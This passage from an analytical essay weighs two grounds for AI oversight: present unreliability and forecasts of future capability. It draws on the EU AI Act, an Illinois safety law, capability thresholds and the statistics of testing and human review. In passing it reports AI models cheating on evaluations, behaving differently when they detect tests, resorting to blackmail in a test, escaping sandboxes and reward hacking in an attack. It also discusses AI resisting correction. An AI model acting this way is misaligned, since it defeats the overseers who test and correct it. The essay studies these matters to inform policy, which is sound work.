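This reply doesn't answer Marcus, however. He thinks the forecasts are wrong, but his argument about their effects could hold even if they were right. An honest public warning that a museum has a broken lock may still attract burglars. So someone who believes dangerous AI is close still has to consider whether a public warning will lead governments to restrain developers or to compete for what they make.

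### Whether dwelling on errors breeds complacency

The journalist Casey Newton made the reverse complaint in December 2024, arguing in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* that people who dwell on AI's mistakes stop noticing how powerful it is becoming. He divided critics into those who think AI is "fake and sucks" and those who think it is "real and dangerous". He wrote that the first group focuses on "the floor of AI's current abilities" while developers keep raising the ceiling.

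Newton's main example was Marcus, who had enjoyed publishing questions that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong. By 2023, GPT-4 answered them correctly. Marcus told Newton that developers often train models on the exact examples he publishes, so the models may still fail on slight variations. Newton also cited ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users and, as evidence of misuse, a statement by Amazon's security chief that attempted attacks on the company had risen from about 100 million to 750 million a day within six or seven months. The attack figures don't show how many attempts involved AI.

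In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus replied that Newton had set up a false choice, because a model that cannot recognize facts or makes things up can still write propaganda or pick targets for a weapon. Marcus expected AGI to come eventually, but not soon. He said that even a 5% chance that he was wrong about the limits of language models would be reason to prepare at once, and he called for a global treaty because treaties tend to take a decade.

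Marcus's focus on errors did not make him complacent about oversight, but it may have made him complacent about timing. In a second reply, *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, he argued that progress had slowed since 2022. In a draft from summer 2025, he listed failures such as miscounting letters and misreading clocks as reasons to reject forecasts of AGI within two or three years. He also wrote that talk of AGI risk would become relevant only if models could outcompete human scientists, and that he saw no evidence of this outside menial work. AI then advanced much faster in mathematics than most forecasters expected, even though agents hardly became more consistent.

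Newton was mostly worried about readers, though. He admitted that Marcus doesn't quite say AI is fake, but thought Marcus's arguments reassured people who do. The charge fits some other sceptics better. Pixel Envy's *Ed Zitron Is Not an A.I. Skeptic* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who complains that the writer Ed Zitron doubts AI's usefulness, its revenue figures and its planned data centres all at once, and so calls too many things impossible to sort his claims by plausibility.

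In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, Karpf, who teaches at George Washington University, objects that attention to a technology's power can also hide its errors. He distinguishes technologies that work as intended but have unexpected effects at scale from those that institutions adopt before anyone has fixed their flaws. His example of the second is ShotSpotter, a system of microphones that is supposed to tell police where someone has fired a gun. In 2012 the *New York Times* reported on whether such a system threatened privacy, a worry that largely assumes it works. By 2024 the *Times* was reporting an audit that found ShotSpotter wasted officers' time. Police departments had spent millions on it, and Karpf writes that its errors led officers to harass Black residents.

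ShotSpotter shows how debating a product's power can distract from whether it works. But by Karpf's account it never became good enough to rely on, whereas language models have improved a great deal, so it is a poor guide to where AI is heading. Karpf accepts that generative AI works better than ShotSpotter and that Newton's impatience with sceptics who won't admit progress is fair. He still thinks that wrong predictions deserve less forgiveness the more powerful the people who make them, since an executive's forecast can attract billions of dollars or block a rival public project. This is a good rule for deciding whom journalists should question hardest, but it doesn't help a government decide which forecast to prepare for, because a sceptic with no power can also be wrong, and officials may find his forecast convenient.

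Hoes and Gilardi's experiments don't settle whether Newton is right about readers. They chart the average ratings of a group that read about immediate harms, but they discuss only the effects of the catastrophic headlines. They also count job losses among the immediate harms, and job losses don't suggest that AI is weak. A proper test would show people stories about AI inventing court cases and miscounting letters, then ask how capable they expect AI to be in five years and how much they would spend on preparing for it.

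## Which rules does each ground support, and where do they conflict?

The argument for Ana's citation checks depends on AI being unreliable now, while the argument for limiting how powerful a developer's next model may be depends on forecasts of future capability. Both grounds support many other rules, though often in different versions.

The table sorts seven instruments, with examples mostly from the European Union's AI Act and a 2026 Illinois law. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

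| Instrument | What it does | Ground | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy standards | Set how well a system must perform in a given use | Present | AI Act, Article 15 |
| Liability | Makes companies pay for harm | **Both**, but weaker for the forecast | Air Canada's chatbot case |
| Incident reporting | Tells officials about failures | **Both** | AI Act, Article 55; Illinois |
| Independent audits | Let outsiders check what a developer does | **Both** | Illinois |
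| Capability triggers | Impose duties once a system reaches a stated level | Forecast | AI Act, Article 51 |
| Security of model weights | Makes a model harder to steal | Forecast | AI Act, Article 55 |
| Limits on training | Stop developers from building stronger models | Forecast | In neither law |

Liability works less well against catastrophes than against everyday errors, because a company can't pay out more than it has. If a developer worth $50 billion caused $300 billion of damage, its victims could recover at most a sixth of their losses, so liability would give it too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes. Bengio and colleagues still want developers to be liable, including for harm that foreseeably results from releasing a powerful, unpredictable system. This version draws on both grounds, since the company is responsible partly because the system is unpredictable.

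Both grounds support incident reporting, but they require different reports. To estimate how often an airline's chatbot misleads customers, officials need reports of ordinary mistakes and a count of all conversations. To prepare for more capable agents, they need quick reports of episodes like the July attack on Hugging Face, even if nobody lost much money. A law that covered only incidents with large losses would miss both kinds of incident.

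### Two sets of rules in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates some AI systems because of their use and others because of their capability. Its "high-risk" rules apply to uses such as sorting job applications, and to safety-related AI in products such as medical devices. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, these rules address risks such as unpredictable behaviour and poor accuracy. This wording nearly matches the argument from present unreliability.

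The central requirement, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, is that high-risk systems reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently throughout their lives. Their instructions must also state how accurate they are. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, though how well human reviewers do so is a separate question.

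These requirements cover much of what Rabanser and colleagues mean by reliability. But Article 15 doesn't require developers to report whether a system is less confident in its wrong answers, which an insurer would need to know to decide which claims to check. The word "appropriate" also leaves the hard decisions to whoever writes the technical standards. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions and in the corresponding ones for the most capable models.

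A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from high-impact capabilities. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs in this class if technical evaluation shows that it has such capabilities, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent ones. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic).

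Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk to test the model, including by attacking it on purpose, and to reduce any systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and hacking. Article 55 sets no minimum accuracy, so a developer could comply even if its model often invented court cases.

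The rules based on the forecast came into force first. The European Commission's AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after developers' duties began to apply (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from the same day, but the amending regulation moved them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the AI Office can demand documents, examine general-purpose models and order their developers to reduce risks. It can also fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

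The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities, so the delay doesn't show that legislators found the forecast more convincing. An accuracy standard has to define what is good enough for each use, whereas a threshold for training compute is a single number that affects few companies. Some rules on present harms also started on time. Since August, chatbots have had to tell users that they are not human. A ban due in December 2026 on AI systems that make fake nude pictures of real people without their consent fits neither ground, because these systems do harm by working as intended.

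The delay will still have effects after it officially ends, because a high-risk system that is on the market before the new date stays exempt until its developer significantly changes the design, even if the developer keeps selling new copies. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 might never have to meet Article 15, unless it is meant for public authorities, in which case the deadline is August 2030. The exemption gives the developer a reason not to fix a faulty design.

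Enforcing the rules for general-purpose models will depend on staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the organisation Pour Demain found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

### The Illinois law

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state law of its kind, after California's and New York's, and the first to require annual independent audits. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), developers of the most advanced models must undergo the audits if they earned more than $500 million in the previous year.

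The law rests almost entirely on the forecast ground. Its main duty, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), is to publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The plan must cover models that a company uses only internally, which is sensible because the agents in the July attack were part of a test rather than a product on sale. According to the software distributor Carahsoft, developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These requirements do not help people harmed by present unreliability, such as a Chicago lawyer whose chatbot invents a citation.

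| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, models with systemic risk | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies because of | Use | Capability, presumed from compute | Advanced models, plus revenue for audits |
| Main duties | Accuracy, robustness, human oversight | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Published safety plan, incident reports, audits |
| Starts | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025, enforced from August 2026 | January 2027 |
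| Main ground | Present | Forecast | Forecast |

The maximum penalty in Illinois is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The EU's maximum is 3% of turnover, which would be $300 million for a developer with a turnover of $10 billion, a hundred times the Illinois maximum for a later violation. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* also describes a process that could let developers satisfy the state's rules by complying with federal ones that are at least as strict.

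### Capability triggers

Bengio and colleagues want some rules to take effect automatically when AI systems reach stated capabilities. A parliament could decide today, for example, that any developer whose model can break into well-defended networks must protect the model's weights even from government hackers. The rule would apply soon if AI advances quickly and might never apply if progress stalls.

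People who expect different dates can agree more easily on a rule that takes effect only when models reach a given capability. Suppose the rule would cost developers $1 billion a year. Ben is sure that models will reach the capability in 2028. Chloe gives that a 10% chance and thinks that otherwise it won't happen before 2038. A rule that started in 2028 regardless would cost $10 billion over those ten years. If the rule waits for the capability, Ben still expects it to cost $10 billion, but Chloe expects it to cost only $1 billion, plus the price of testing. Ben gets protection when he thinks people will need it, and Chloe has much less reason to object.

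They still have to agree on which capabilities are dangerous. LeCun in effect proposed a capability trigger in 2023, when he said that the time to worry about existential risk would come once a system could rival a cat at learning. But a model that could rob banks online and still learned more slowly than a cat would not have set it off.

Bengio and colleagues also want developers to make "safety cases", as aircraft makers already do. These are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system will stay within set limits. The developer of a weak system could make its case easily, so the requirement becomes more demanding as capability rises, even if nobody has chosen a threshold. Until governments finish writing laws, Bengio and colleagues want companies to publish "if-then" commitments, which name the precautions they will take if tests reveal particular dangerous capabilities. Companies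 can rewrite these commitments, which is a reason not to rely on them for long.

### When the measurement is poor

A trigger fails if testers miss the capability. If a model completes an attack in 7% of independent runs, testers would need 42 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Bengio and colleagues therefore argue for large safety margins, so that precautions begin before a model appears dangerous in tests. A larger margin will also apply those precautions to more harmless models, though better tests would reduce that number.

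Capability triggers and accuracy standards need different measures. Regulators should check whether any attempt succeeds when judging if an agent is dangerous, and whether nearly all attempts succeed when judging if a clinic can depend on it. An average success rate can make an agent look both less dangerous and more dependable than it is.

Whether a trigger applies can also depend on how the test is graded. Suppose a law covered models with a 50% time horizon above 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below that threshold if METR counted attempts involving cheating as failures (11.3 hours), but above it if METR discarded them (71 hours). Such a law would have to specify how testers should treat cheating.

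Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six oversight arrangements and argues that disclosure works well only for simpler systems. American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Its workings are a trade secret, but any competent statistician could assess it if a court forced the company to reveal them. Rost argues that even full access to an advanced model's weights doesn't solve the problem of models adjusting their behaviour during tests. But he made all the ratings in the comparison himself, and he accepts that oversight of the most capable systems may look weak only because it was voluntary.

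The EU's compute threshold avoids some of these difficulties, because a developer can calculate a model's training compute without testing its behaviour. But compute is a crude guide to capability. If training algorithms become 2.5 times more efficient every year, as Bengio and colleagues report, then after three years a developer could match a model at the threshold of 10²⁵ operations using only about 6.4 × 10²³. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that many such thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from extra training on top of an existing model. He adds that as leading developers use more compute, a fixed threshold eventually covers unremarkable models from small firms that may struggle to comply.

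Which error is worse depends on the danger. If society adapts to each new capability, the rules should follow the most advanced models and stop covering older ones. But if a model can help someone make a dangerous virus, a cheap copy three years later may be as dangerous as the original. In a Q&A, the European Commission says systemic risks come from the most advanced models at any given time or from others with an equivalent impact. That doesn't quite settle whether older models should stay covered. The Commission is also reviewing the threshold.

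Ball would rather regulate companies than models. He expects AI to match people soon at a wide range of mental work, so he accepts much of the forecast ground, but he doubts that an ordinary government regulator could adapt fast enough. He proposes that private bodies, authorised and supervised by the government, certify developers who volunteer. In return, those developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. This conflicts with the use of liability, because a person defrauded with the help of a certified developer's model could no longer sue the developer. Rules for companies also have thresholds, so a small firm with a very capable model could fall below the Illinois revenue limit and escape the audit.

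### Restricting access or building defences

Limits on training can conflict with the argument from present unreliability. Newer agents break fewer rules, so a halt to development would leave airline customers with worse agents for longer. Less would be lost on consistency, which has hardly improved as models have become more capable. Accuracy standards can also conflict with the argument from future capability, because developers may meet them by building a stronger model, and a model that writes better software may also be better at breaking into it.

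A broader conflict is over who should have powerful models. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor oppose what they call nonproliferation, keeping powerful models in few hands, for example by licensing developers or stopping them from publishing model weights. They argue that such rules are hard to enforce, concentrate power in a few companies, and make society fragile, because a single flaw or leak then affects everyone who depends on those companies. They prefer resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it. Against phishing, this means better email filters, since a model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster.

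The present unreliability of AI models strengthens the argument for making them available to download. The more often models fail, the riskier it is for every hospital to use the same one. Independent researchers can also look for errors more easily in a model they can download.

Bengio and colleagues reply, in effect, that resilience may come too late. They expect AI systems eventually to get round any defence that people build without AI. Stronger defences would use AI, which researchers must first learn to make safe. Bengio and colleagues want governments to be able to control access to exceptionally capable systems, and even halt their development, until adequate protections are ready. Some harms also leave little time for recovery. Vaccinating a whole population, for example, takes much longer than installing an existing software fix, which a company can do overnight.

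Much of this disagreement depends on how long restrictions last and how fast people can build defences. Ball estimates that any AI capability that is expensive now will cost about a tenth as much within roughly 12 months. Restricting access might therefore give defenders a year or so before many more people could afford the capability. If hospitals need three months to repair a newly discovered flaw in their software, a year is plenty. If protection against a new kind of pathogen takes five years, neither restriction nor resilience is enough, though a year's delay would still be slightly better than releasing the model at once.

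A government could compromise by letting defenders use a powerful model first and allowing wider release later. This would answer part of the complaint about concentrated power if the restriction had an end date and the people who benefited from it couldn't extend it. Releasing a model's weights is permanent, because the developer can't recall the copies, and Ball notes that anyone who has them can cheaply remove the model's safeguards. In 2025 he still thought the benefits of the best open models probably outweighed the added risk, but he accepted that this could change with the next generation.

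### How much evidence should come first

People who accept the same facts can still disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it regulates. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that a very high standard of evidence leads governments to neglect harms that are unprecedented or hard to measure. Tobacco companies delayed regulation for decades by calling for more research, and AI companies control much of the evidence about their own models. Casper and colleagues therefore want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, such as registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

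Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, give evidence a more central place, but they also want policy to help produce it faster. They favour more disclosure by developers, monitoring of harm after release, and legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith. Both groups would make companies reveal more, so their practical dispute is narrower than the two titles suggest. They differ mainly in how much they worry that a demand for evidence will become an excuse for delay.

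Applying a single standard of evidence to all AI rules would favour those based on present unreliability. Court records and repeated tests can show that current systems fail, but a forecast of catastrophe has no comparable record. An official who acted only on strong evidence would therefore regulate current chatbots but not future models. But if missing evidence never counted against a rule, no finding could count against it. Legislators can reduce this problem by stating in advance which findings would make them tighten or repeal a rule, as a capability trigger does for tightening.

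The EU's timetable suggests that evidence doesn't determine the order in which rules take effect. The rules that legislators postponed, those for high-risk systems, address failures that researchers have measured repeatedly.

### Agreeing on rules without agreeing on reasons

In *Bridging the gap*, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas (2021) propose that researchers concerned with near-term problems cooperate with those concerned with long-term ones through an "incompletely theorized agreement". This is the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's term for agreement on a practical decision among people who disagree about the principles behind it. For example, two neighbours can both want a lower speed limit, one for her children's safety and the other to reduce noise. Such an agreement avoids the discursive dilemma because nobody has to vote on the reasons.

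SB 315 looks like an example. According to the local radio station Rewind 93.5, lawmakers amended the bill to address concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the group Secure AI and the state's emergency management agency. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the shared approach of the three state laws as the basis for a national standard. These groups presumably had different reasons. An emergency agency wants early warning, whereas a company may prefer one set of rules to fifty. Agreement also required a concession. One amendment made clear that the law gives private citizens no new right to sue, so anyone who supported the bill to help individual victims got much less than they wanted.

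A coalition like this can split when officials have to apply the wording its members agreed on. Ana and Ben can both vote for a duty to report "serious incidents", but an agency with ten inspectors then has to choose whether to spend the year investigating wrongly refused refunds or agents that escape their sandboxes. The coalition can also split when the two grounds support opposite rules. Ana may want developers to publish their models' weights so that outsiders can find errors, while Ben wants the weights kept private.

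Opponents can also attack one half of a joint bill. The EU's legislators postponed the high-risk rules without changing the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, and Illinois legislators could do something similar to a bill with both Ana's citation checks and Ben's capability trigger. If they proposed dropping the citation checks, Ben would have no reason of his own to defend them. He might defend them to keep Ana's vote for the trigger, but only while he needed her vote.

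## Would the case for oversight weaken if AI systems became reliable?

Ana would have little reason to keep her citation checks if chatbots stopped inventing court cases. Ben might worry more, since a more reliable agent is also better at carrying out a long attack. Critics of the dual argument find this suspicious because, if errors and fewer errors both justify oversight, it seems that no evidence could count against oversight.

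### The charge of unfalsifiability

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the three founders of the AI company Mechanize, make a version of this complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They direct it at one book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, rather than at oversight in general. The book argues that if developers keep using methods like today's, AI systems will acquire aims alien to ours and kill everyone once they are powerful enough.

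Barnett and colleagues ask what the theory predicts about the models people already use, without asking to see a hostile superintelligence. They call a theory that predicts nothing about these models "functionally unfalsifiable". Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to the models' friendly behaviour because developers trained them to be friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same reasoning could explain away anyone's kindness. A coworker who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody believes that without specific evidence.

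The comparison is a little too favourable to AI, because we know a lot about what colleagues generally want and hardly anything comparable about a new model. But Yudkowsky and Soares count bad behaviour, such as a model resorting to blackmail in a test, as evidence for their view, so they can't treat good behaviour as no evidence at all. They can consistently say that each friendly conversation is very slight evidence against their view, while a rare hostile act is strong evidence for it.

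Barnett and colleagues expect developers to make AI safe as engineers made cars and planes safe, by releasing versions, observing problems and fixing them. Yudkowsky and Soares think this method fails once a system is strong enough to kill everyone, because nobody can then correct it. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle stage, in which AI is hard to control but can't take over. They compare AI at that stage to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't conquer the world. Fixing problems as they appear requires people who look for faults and have the power to correct them, so their argument also supports a modest kind of oversight. They also accept that sycophancy and "reward hacking" (getting a good score without doing the task as intended) are real risks. The July attack on Hugging Face, eight months after their essay, looks more like reward hacking than like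 alien hatred of people.

### Why both results can't strengthen the case

Probability theory rules out the worst version of the dual argument. For any claim H and any possible result E,

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The probability of a claim before a test is the average of its probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. If there are two possible results and one would raise the probability, the other must lower it. So errors and improvement can't both strengthen the overall case for oversight, whatever probabilities someone assigns.

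Each result can still strengthen a different ground for oversight. In the invented example below, systems have a 50% chance of becoming reliable, and the two grounds are independent once we know whether the systems became reliable.

| | If systems become reliable | If they don't | Before anyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present ground holds | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Forecast ground holds | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
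| At least one holds | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.79 |

Reliability makes the forecast ground more probable here but lowers the chance that at least one ground holds from 0.79 to 0.65. The case for oversight therefore weakens but doesn't disappear, and what remains mostly supports Ben's rules.

People who make a dual argument can show good faith by naming in advance what would weaken each part of it:

| Claim | Observation that would weaken it |
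|---|---|
| Systems fail too often for a use | A failure rate below the limit for that use, over enough realistic trials |
| Users can't tell which answers are wrong | Confidence figures that separate right answers from wrong ones |
| Capability will keep rising | Several years of little progress on long tasks despite growing investment |
| Misbehaviour will persist as capability rises | Fewer scope violations in each stronger model, including when it can't tell that anyone is watching |
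| Capable systems could do very large harm | Defenders who repeatedly contain the strongest agents in realistic attacks |

In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), Kapoor, Narayanan and three of the people behind *AI 2027* predict that rare errors will keep AI unsuitable for high-assurance settings through at least 2029, unless strong AGI comes first. If a hospital could show in 2028 that an unsupervised agent set drug doses more safely than its staff, that would count against the prediction and weaken the argument from present unreliability for overseeing AI in that use.

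Other tests are too vague to settle the question. *Worlds where I wouldn't worry about AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists conditions that would reassure its author, such as that alignment is easy or that truly dangerous AI is hard to build. These conditions are relevant, but someone still has to specify which test results would show that alignment is easy.

The objection also partly applies to forecasts of how much AI speeds up its own development. The blog Second Thoughts discusses an estimate that this speed-up had reached only 17% of what *AI 2027* predicted. One of the forecasters replied that nobody can observe the speed-up directly, and that most of the gap came from revising its estimated starting value. The same group later calculated that the speed-up was ahead of the scenario. Estimates that depend this much on judgement are a poor test of the forecast, even when they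 are honest.

The complaint is strongest against confident forecasts of extinction. *Not Even Wrong*, from the Cosmos Institute, contrasts estimates of AI doom with the work of John Graunt, a merchant who used London's death records in 1662 to work out that about 36 in 100 children died before the age of six. Nobody can check an extinction estimate the way anyone could check Graunt's sums, and the decisive evidence would come too late to use. This is as much a reason to distrust a forecast of 0.1% as one of 95%. People who expect powerful, friendly AI and people who expect powerful, hostile AI may predict much the same observations for years.

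### Reliable agents with the wrong aims

An AI agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated and still need to be switched off. Suppose a hospital tells an agent to shorten its waiting list, and the agent removes every patient who misses one phone call. It does this on every run, however the staff word the request, and when it is 99% confident that the list will shrink, it is right 99% of the time.

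Rabanser and colleagues also warn that an agent can score well on their metrics while pursuing goals its users don't share. They consider reliability necessary but not sufficient for safe use. Their measure of rule-breaking might catch the hospital agent, but only if somebody had written a rule about missed calls.

Calibration doesn't help, because the agent's confidence refers to the goal it is pursuing. Asking the agent about its values may not help either, since it could have flawed values and be unable to report them.

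Reliability makes some misaligned agents easier to correct, because a wrong aim is easier to find when it is pursued consistently. A hospital that audits ten removals will probably notice that all ten patients had missed a call, whereas an erratic agent might leave no pattern. Reliability helps least when the wrong aim affects behaviour only in situations that testers never create, such as when an agent gains control of an entire network.

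### Oversight until people can verify aims

One influential proposal is that AI systems should accept human correction until people can check the systems' values. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which explains how the company wants its models to behave and why, asks them not to undermine legitimate human efforts to stop, correct or retrain them, even when a model is confident it is right. The models may object openly and refuse to take part in something abhorrent, but they shouldn't lie, sabotage work or try to escape.

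The argument compares four cases:

| | Accepts correction | Resists correction |
|---|---|---|
| **Good values** | People lose a little value | People may be fine, but only by luck |
| **Bad values** | People can prevent a disaster | The result could be catastrophic |

Let q be the probability that a model has bad values, L the loss if such a model resists correction, and c the value lost when a good model gives way to people who are wrong. Accepting correction is better on average if

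qL > (1 − q)c

If L is 1,000 times c, independence becomes the better bet only when q falls below about 0.1%, which would require the model to have extremely trustworthy values.

The calculation assumes that a model with bad values would still accept correction. Anthropic tries to make this more likely by training models to value accepting correction for its own sake, independently of their other values. But if training can fail to produce good values, it can fail to produce this one too. The calculation also assumes that the overseers are decent. The constitution concedes that a model that always submits is only as good as the people who control it.

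The obvious objection is that this arrangement has no end date. Anthropic expects to give its models more autonomy as research matures and trust grows, and it admits that it may impose limits it would regret if it could verify a model's values. But its passages on correction give no measurable test for when to loosen control. Anthropic's official processes also have the final say when the company, its customers and its users disagree about safety. Without a test, the company could keep tight control of its models indefinitely, or loosen it early because autonomous agents sell better.

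A test would be a better basis for relaxing oversight than a fixed date, since nobody knows when researchers will learn to verify a model's values. Researchers could secretly train a bad aim into some models and ask auditors to find it. If the auditors found the aim in each of 59 models, we could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than about 5% of such aims. Planted aims may be easier to find than those that arise by accident, so passing this test would be a minimum requirement.

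A commenter in *Claude's new constitution*, a LessWrong discussion, thinks Anthropic has made verification harder by giving its models complicated values. If a model's only job is to follow instructions, any refusal is a warning sign, but if it also has a conscience, a refusal might be a fault or the conscience working. This is a real drawback, although a model that obeyed every instruction would also obey criminals.

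Even if an AI's values were verified, people might still need to oversee it. The constitution compares its reliance on a model's judgement to the trust we place in experienced professionals. In *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, the Integrity Institute objects that professionals have this freedom partly because they are accountable, for example through licensing. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, makes a related argument about a superintelligent system with authority over people. Rost points out that parliaments can delegate decisions to a central bank because they can monitor it and take the power back, and draws on Pettit's view that people are unfree under anyone who could interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. On this view, even a perfectly kind and competent ruler dominates people if nobody can challenge the ruler. The argument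 applies to an agent that decides who receives housing benefit, though not to a spellchecker. However accurate the agent became, claimants would still have a reason to want an appeal.

### How many clean trials reliability takes

Even for ordinary errors, it takes a lot of evidence to show that an agent is reliable enough to leave alone. If an agent fails each trial independently with probability p, its chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that the agent's failure rate is below about 3/n.

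| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 10,000 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 43 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 30 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 300 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 820 years |

According to Rabanser and colleagues, SIL 4, the strictest level of an industrial safety standard, requires a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000. The last row corresponds to the American target for catastrophic errors in aviation, which counts flight hours instead of trials. An agent that failed once would need about 4.7 million trials to support a bound of one in a million, compared with 3 million for an agent with no failures.

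These figures also hold only if the agent stays the same. A developer that replaced its model every four months would reach only 1.2 million trials at this pace before having to start again. The trials must resemble real use, too. Trials with three million polite customers would reveal little about what an agent does when someone tries to trick it, and models that can detect a test may behave differently during one. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time, because databases and tools change and an agent's reliability can decline unnoticed.

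Engineers often avoid such large tests by adding a separate safeguard. Suppose an agent attempts a ruinous bank transfer in at most one in 1,000 tasks, and an independent program fails to block at most one in 1,000 of those transfers. Together they let a ruinous transfer through in at most one in a million tasks. Testers could support each figure with about 3,000 clean trials, or 6,000 in all, instead of the 3 million needed to test the agent alone, although they would be only about 90% confident that both figures hold. The two rates can't be multiplied this way if the safeguard is a copy of the same model. But if the safeguard is separate, reaching one in a million with oversight can take far less testing than proving that the agent doesn't need oversight.

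### What happens to human checking

A trial counts as clean only if somebody would have noticed a failure. If people notice half of all failures, n trials without a reported failure support an upper bound of only 6/n on the failure rate, so showing that the rate is below one in a million takes six million trials. The quality of human checking therefore limits how much anyone can learn from an agent's record.

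Checking tends to get worse as errors become rare. Suppose an agent is wrong 20% of the time and a reviewer catches 90% of its errors, so 2% of its answers are wrong and get through. If the agent improves until it is wrong only 1% of the time, and the reviewer becomes less careful and catches only 50% of errors, then 0.5% of answers are wrong and get through. That is a quarter as many as before, despite the weaker check.

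The weakness matters if the agent suddenly gets worse. If a faulty update returned its error rate to 20%, a reviewer who still caught only half of the errors would let through wrong answers in 10% of cases, five times as many as at the start. The manager would have had no warning from the statistics on wrong answers, because those had been improving until the update.

Reviewers skim because of cost as well as inattention. Suppose a check costs $5 of the reviewer's time and a missed error costs $100. At a 20% error rate, a check that catches 90% of errors saves $18 on average. At 1%, even a perfect check saves only $1, less than the check costs, so a sensible reviewer will start to skim. Skimming is reasonable when the errors are small, but it is dangerous if a rare error could delete a database.

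False alarms also discourage reviewers. Suppose the reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers. She stops 180 errors and rejects 40 good answers per 1,000 at the old error rate, so 82% of her objections are right. At the new rate, she stops five errors and rejects about 50 good answers, so only 9% of her objections are right. Her colleagues will soon learn to ignore her objections, and she may stop trusting them herself. Even without counting her wages, the check is worth keeping only if a missed error does at least about ten times as much harm as a rejected good answer.

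Employers can measure this decline by planting errors. Airports insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice, and an insurer could slip wrongly decided claims into a reviewer's queue. Planting errors also makes them more frequent, which may help keep the reviewer alert. But it takes time, and it measures only her ability to catch the kinds of error the employer thought of.

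### Relaxing oversight in steps

Few advocates of oversight want the same amount forever. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation set minimum scores for consistency and safety before it moves an agent from a closed pilot into real use, and demand more reliability as the agent gains autonomy. The developer could justify each step with a safety case of the kind Bengio and colleagues propose, and would have to state what the agent may now do alone, why the evidence covers that use, and what would make the argument fail.

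American medical regulation already has some of these features. Rost reports that by early 2025 the Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them in radiology. The agency can approve in advance a plan for controlling changes to a device after it goes on sale. It also collects reports of harm and can recall a device. But most of these devices do one narrow job, and none used generative AI, so the agency's record doesn't show that the method would work for an AI agent that people can ask for almost anything.

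The right pace depends on what an error costs. If reviewers check a random share s of an agent's actions and notice a share d of the errors they see, the expected number of errors until they notice one is

1/(s × d)

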